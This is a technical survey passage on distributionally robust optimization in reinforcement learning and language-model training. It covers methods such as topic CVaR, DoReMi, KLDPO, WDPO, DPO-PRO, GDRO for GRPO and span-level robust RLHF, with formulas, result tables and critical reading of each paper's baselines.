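In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) changes the radius as the agent improves, whereas grid search and the bilevel method look for settings that suit the finished model. An adversary perturbs the simulator by choosing the worst distribution of next states within a KL ball of radius $\rho$. A large fixed radius makes every action look bad to an untrained agent, which slows learning or makes it unstable.

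The radius multiplier $\lambda$ measures the difficulty. It equals the loss in value per unit of extra radius at a single step, so over a long run the agent's worst-case reward falls at a rate of $C\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average multiplier and $C=\delta/(1-\delta)$ for a discount factor $\delta$ on future rewards. The schedule moves the radius toward a target $\rho_{\max}$ and slows down when robustness costs the agent a lot:

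$$\rho\leftarrow\rho-s\big(C\bar\lambda+2a(\rho-\rho_{\max})\big),$$

where $s$ is a step size and $a$ sets the pull toward the target. The update stops at $\rho=\rho_{\max}-C\bar\lambda/(2a)$, so the agent never quite trains at the target. With $\delta=0.99$, $\bar\lambda=0.01$ and $a=10$, the final radius is about 0.05 too small. A larger $a$ closes this gap but brings back the problem of a radius that grows too quickly.

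Tests on four simulated robots added noise to the actions, the observations or the physics. The new schedule raised the average reward by 24.1% over the baselines, which included ordinary training and other schedules. The table shows rewards for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with random changes to its physics.

| Training | Changes of up to 10% | Changes of up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no adversary) | 1,083 | 416 |
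| Large fixed radius | 529 | 267 |
| Radius rising at a constant rate | 894 | 413 |
| Radius adjusted by the multiplier | 1,280 | 474 |

The large fixed radius did much worse than ordinary training, even under the perturbations it was meant to handle. Increasing the radius steadily roughly matched ordinary training under strong perturbations and did worse under mild ones, so a gradual start was not enough on this robot. These results are averages over five seeds. At the 50% level, the adaptive schedule's confidence interval (±107) includes the result of ordinary training.

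The schedule starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it, while a fixed multiplier in supervised training does the reverse, because the implied radius shrinks as the losses do. Satheesh and colleagues did not compare their schedule with a fixed multiplier, so their results do not show which direction is better. Unlike the bilevel method, their schedule needs no held-out data, because computing the worst case already produces the multiplier.

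## 2019 to 2026: robust objectives in language-model training

The argument that reweighting cannot change the trained model applies to networks that reach zero loss on every training example. A language model pretrained on a corpus too large to memorize cannot do this, because several next words are usually possible. Its loss stays well above zero and differs between kinds of text, so the adversary's weights still affect the trained model. But a high loss can now mean either that the model has learned a kind of text badly or that the text is hard to predict.

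### Topics, and the loss that even a perfect model would have

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, measured how poorly a model predicts a rare kind of text after ordinary training. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training data and newswire sentences the rest, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

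CVaR over single sentences would put most of its weight on the strangest sentences, many of them ungrammatical. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which infers topics from words that occur together. Their adversary can change only the topics' proportions, and can multiply each by at most $1/\alpha$. If reviews make up 10% of the data and $\alpha=0.2$, it can raise their share to 50%.

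They also subtract a baseline from each topic's loss. Suppose the model's loss per word is 4.5 on news and 3.8 on reviews, and the best possible losses are 4.4 and 3.3. An adversary that maximizes the raw loss picks news, where the model can improve by only 0.1. After subtraction, the excess losses are 0.1 on news and 0.5 on reviews, so the adversary picks reviews. The excess loss is the KL divergence between the topic's true distribution and the model's.

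Nobody knows the best possible loss, so Oren and colleagues estimate it with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before. The estimate is crude, but it works as long as it is wrong by the same amount for every topic. If it is 1.0 too high for both topics above, the excess losses become $-0.9$ and $-0.5$, and the adversary still picks reviews.

The dual form fails here for the same reason as in group DRO, so the algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's past losses. At each step it sorts the topics by this average and gives those with the highest averages their maximum weight until the weights sum to one. Sagawa and colleagues later replaced this abrupt switching with multiplicative updates.

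Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, recovering about half of the 11 points lost. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it lowered perplexity by 4 points. These figures do not separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of giving rare topics a larger fixed weight.

DoReMi, a 2023 method by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, uses group DRO to choose such fixed weights. It trains a small 280-million-parameter model on a corpus divided into domains, such as web pages, books and code. The adversary weights the domains based on each domain's loss minus that of a reference model trained earlier. DoReMi then averages these weights over the run and uses the averages as data proportions for ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model.

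On the Pile, a public text collection, this raised average accuracy on later tasks by 6.5 points over the collection's default proportions. On a second corpus it matched proportions tuned on the later tasks. The second comparison is fairer and suggests that the adversary's main benefit is avoiding this tuning. Later evidence for group DRO in language models is mixed. Group DRO mostly did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the clinical tests of Fodeh and colleagues, though their groups were of a different kind.

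### A worst case around preference data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Let $R(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ under the model divided by its probability under the reference copy. For a pair with preferred answer $a^w$ and rejected answer $a^l$, the loss is

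$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log R(a^w)-\log R(a^l),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Unlike the pretraining loss, this one can approach zero, because each pair has a single label that the model can memorize. The stopping time therefore matters, as it did for image classifiers.

A model's users may not share the preferences in its training data. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) put an uncertainty set around the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels, and derive two trainable losses from it.

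*KLDPO* uses a KL set and weights each pair by

$$q_i\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. These are the KL weights of the earlier sections, with the temperature $\tau$ fixed by hand. Xu and colleagues describe the subtraction of $\bar\ell$ as a threshold, but it has no effect on the weights, because it multiplies all of them by the same factor before they are scaled to sum to one.

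If training starts from the reference model, $h$ is initially zero for every pair, so every loss is $\log2\approx0.69$ and the weights are uniform. The adversary grows stronger as the losses spread out, whereas in ordinary supervised training with a fixed multiplier it weakens over time. Xu and colleagues use $\tau=0.005$ for some of their models, and at that temperature a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

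*WDPO* uses a Wasserstein set. If the adversary moves input $z_i$ by a small $\delta_i$, the loss rises by about $\nabla_z\ell_i\cdot\delta_i$. The radius limits the root-mean-square length of the moves to $\rho$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the worst case is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|^2}.$$

A penalty on the gradient with respect to the input replaces the inner maximization. This approximation holds for radii that shrink like one over the square root of the number of pairs. Training with the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which takes much more computation. Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model because they lacked computing power.

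Xu and colleagues' theory covers log-linear models, in which the log-probability of an answer is a linear function of the parameters plus a normalizing term. With $n$ preference pairs, their bound on the error in the robust parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data rather than four. They leave open whether a better rate is possible.

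Xu and colleagues tested the methods under shifted preferences in two experiments. In the first, they trained a GPT-2 model on preferences that mixed mostly fear with a little anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training ones but got much worse as the mixture moved toward anger, while both robust methods stayed stable. In the second, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on pairs of reward objectives and scored them on five objectives, three of which were not in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

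A third experiment used general benchmarks. The table gives scores in percent for some of the settings tested. The last column averages all six benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 8 | 35 | 28.3 |
| 1 billion | KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 | 29.3 |
| 1 billion | WDPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 52 | 9 | 34 | 29.2 |
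| 3 billion | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 | 38.7 |
| 3 billion | WDPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34.0 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 36.8 |
| 8 billion | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42.0 |

KLDPO's average score is higher than DPO's at every model size, although the largest model scores 8 points lower on multistep reasoning with KLDPO. For the smallest model, Xu and colleagues found that DPO's scores hardly changed between two, four and six passes over the data, so the choice of stopping time does not explain the gap at that size.

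The baseline for the largest model looks weak. Trained with DPO, that model scored 3% in mathematics, lower than the model an eighth of its size. DPO probably damaged it, and KLDPO may mainly have damaged it less. Scores from before preference training would show whether this happened, but the main comparison doesn't include them. DPO with a different $\beta$ or a smaller learning rate might also have avoided the damage.

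### An adversary that changes only the labels

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty sets around the whole data distribution are too broad, because the trainer controls the prompts and answers, and only the preferences remain unreliable however much data one collects. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary change only one number per pair of answers, the probability that the first is better.

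The method needs an estimate $q$ of that probability. The estimate can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language model that acts as judge, or the scores of a reward model. The adversary may move $q$ to any $p$ with $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$, which is a chi-square ball. It always moves toward the answer that the model currently disfavors, as far as it can:

$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

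cut off at 0 and 1. There is no multiplier to tune and no search. Each pair has its own worst case, which doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, so small batches give unbiased gradients.

Away from the cutoffs, the robust loss equals the DPO loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ times $|\beta h|$, the strength of the model's preference. For a given preference strength, the penalty is largest when the annotators disagree most. With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the adversary can move the label probability to 0.555, so the robust loss is lowest when the model prefers the first answer with 55.5% confidence instead of 70%. With $q=0.6$, the adversary can cross 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the model has no preference. At this radius, the same is true for every pair with $q$ between about 0.35 and 0.65.

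With ordinary yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 1 or 0, so the square root is zero and the method becomes plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, which applies the same penalty to every pair.

| | KLDPO | WDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary changes | The weight of each pair | The content of each pair | The probability of each label |
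| Labels it needs | Yes or no | Yes or no | Probabilities |
| Setting to choose | Temperature $\tau$ | Radius $\rho$ | Radius $\rho$ |
| Extra computation | Small | A gradient of a gradient | Negligible |
| Unbiased on small batches | No | No | Yes |

Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with Dr. DPO, an earlier KL method, but not with KLDPO or WDPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 60,000 preference pairs and simulated a shift by flipping each preference with probability 0, 0.3 or 0.6. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that a reward model scored above the preferred answer in the dataset.

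| Share of flipped preferences | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

The DPO-PRO paper states that its method beats the baselines on the reward model's measures at every noise level, but at 0.3 it is behind both. When a language model judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO was behind both baselines at noise levels 0 and 0.3 and ahead only at 0.6.

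DPO-PRO has an advantage at a flip rate of 0.6 because it learns almost nothing from misleading data. Flipping 60% of the preferences makes most of the labels wrong, and every $q$ then lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At $\rho=0.1$, DPO-PRO therefore trains the model to be indifferent between the two responses in every pair. The natural baseline would be a model with no preference training, but the results don't include one. They also give one setting each for DPO and Dr. DPO, and three for DPO-PRO.

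In a second test, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote formulas for choosing which mothers in an Indian maternal-health program should receive a phone call. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the preferences flipped, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. There is no obvious reason for noisier labels to nearly double DPO-PRO's score, so the evaluation probably varies a lot.

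### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers is another way to keep hard cases visible. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and a program checks them, so problems the model cannot solve keep producing failures until it improves. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that is unrelated to group DRO despite its name, standardizes the rewards within each prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The standardized reward is called the *advantage*. GRPO raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

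In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) add groups that change during training. They track how often at least one of eight answers to each prompt is correct and sort the prompts into ten bins by this success rate. A prompt changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by a clear margin.

Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, makes the adversary's move in three steps:

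1. Update a running average $S_b$ of the GRPO loss in each bin $b$, with 12% of the weight on the newest batch.
2. Compute the bin's weight $e^{0.65\,S_b}$, capped at 15.
3. Multiply the advantages of all answers in the bin by this weight.

Panaganti and colleagues compute the weights from only the current averages, without building on the previous weights. The value 0.65, which they call the adversary's learning rate, therefore works as an inverse temperature, with $\lambda=1/0.65\approx1.5$. They kept it fixed for all runs. The objective resembles the penalized KL form, with bins in place of examples.

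The paper's formulas imply that the loss behind these weights is a poor measure of difficulty. The standardized advantages of a prompt's answers sum to zero, so at the moment of sampling the prompt's loss is only a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The loss departs from this penalty only as the model changes during the update. The weights also can't help where every sampled answer is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. Early in training the adversary favored bins with higher success rates than the typical prompt, rather than the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues interpret this as a focus on problems within reach, which may be a good way to train.

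The second method, Rollout-GDRO, leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model writes. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 answers per prompt, with an average of 4. If $v_b$ is the variance that one answer contributes to the gradient in bin $b$, and $n_b$ is the number of answers, the noise per prompt is about $v_b/n_b$. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ charges for each answer, and minimizing $v_b/n_b+\mu n_b$ gives

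$$n_b=\sqrt{v_b/\mu}.$$

For two equally common bins with variances 1 and 9, the best way to split eight answers is 2 and 6, which gives an average noise of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for an even split. This uses the same mathematics as a worst case over distributions, but its purpose is to divide up computation.

The algorithm is not given the variances. It finds by trial which numbers of answers give the best results and updates the multiplier by $\mu\leftarrow\mu+0.05\,(\bar n-4)$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of answers used. But a separate selection step, not the multiplier, enforces the budget by making $\bar n$ exactly 4 in every batch, so the update never changes $\mu$.

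Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points; the headline figures of 9% to 13% from Panaganti and colleagues are relative improvements. Mean accuracy rose on all six benchmarks at every size, though sometimes by a small fraction of a point. The extra bookkeeping lengthened one stage of each training step from 0.04 seconds to 0.36 for Prompt-GDRO and 0.45 for Rollout-GDRO.

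Only a smaller test on the MATH benchmark measured worst-group accuracy, which was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for group DRO with fixed problem classes and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. The fixed-class version ended with its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept weight on about 24.

All runs shared one set of GRPO settings, and the main results come from each run's best checkpoint. A baseline with its own search over learning rates and numbers of answers might narrow the gap, as might a simple rule that skips prompts the model has already solved. Panaganti and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and leave tests under distribution shift to future work.

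### Reweighting parts of an answer

A long answer may contain one bad step among many good ones. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight pieces of answers. They start from reinforced token optimization (RTO), a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback that uses a DPO-trained model to give each token its own reward. They update the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes tokens with better-than-expected results more likely and limits how much each update can change the model.

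The method splits each answer into spans wherever the model gave its own token a probability below 5%, since such tokens often begin a new reasoning step. Each span has at least 16 tokens, and each answer has at most eight spans. Answers start with equal weight, which is divided equally among their spans. A span's loss is the average PPO loss of its tokens, so a high loss means the span went worse than expected.

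The KL version fixes the radius at 0.01. For each batch of 256 answers it finds the multiplier by a one-dimensional search and computes the exponential weights from it. The multiplier is therefore new in every batch, unlike the temperatures that other KL methods learn over the whole run. The chi-square version has no multiplier to find. It minimizes

$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

over the span losses, with $\rho=0.1$ and no factor one half in the divergence.

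Both adversaries change the weights only mildly. By the small-radius formula, the KL set adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the average loss, and the chi-square set adds about 0.32. A span whose loss is two standard deviations above the average gets roughly 1.3 times its usual weight under KL and 1.6 times under chi-square, whereas KLDPO can produce far more extreme weights.

The chi-square formula has the same flaw as any penalty on the standard deviation. It gives a negative weight to any span whose loss is more than 3.2 standard deviations below the average, which pushes the model away from spans that went unusually well. A batch can contain up to 2,048 spans, so a few may well have losses that low.

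For mathematics, Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 prompts. The table below lists accuracies in percent. DAPO is another reinforcement-learning method without a robust objective.

| Method | School arithmetic | The same in Spanish | Competition problems | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
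| RTO | 73.2 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| RTO with KL set | 77.3 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| RTO with chi-square set | 78.7 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |

Neither robust version fell below RTO on any mathematics benchmark. Without a distribution shift, when training and test problems both came from the school-arithmetic set, the robust versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%, against 80.2% for RTO. The robust versions took about 16% longer to train.

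The robust runs differed from RTO in two other ways, either of which could account for part of the gain. They collected 512 answers at a time, while RTO collected 256, and they started with a penalty half as strong for drifting from the reference model. Plain PPO also collected 512 answers at a time but kept the stronger penalty, and it did no better than RTO in arithmetic.

On programming tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RTO was a weak baseline. On basic Python problems it scored 60.6%, while the robust versions scored 69.0% and 70.2%, and supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reinforcement learning, scored 69.4%. On competition programming, the robust versions scored 40.0% and 40.5%, supervised fine-tuning 40.5% and DAPO 40.9%. On a third benchmark, HumanEval, the KL version scored 2.4 points lower than RTO.

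In one ablation, reweighting whole answers instead of spans gave 18.6% on the competition problems with both divergences, so using spans added almost 4 points with chi-square but only 0.2 with KL. In another, adding the robust objectives to plain PPO, without RTO's token rewards, raised the school arithmetic score from 73.2% to about 77% but lowered the competition score from 17.0% to 15.8% with KL and 14.2% with chi-square.

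Each result comes from a single training run. The largest gain on the harder problems was 4.4 points, or 22 of 500 questions. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points from sampling error alone, not counting variation between training runs.
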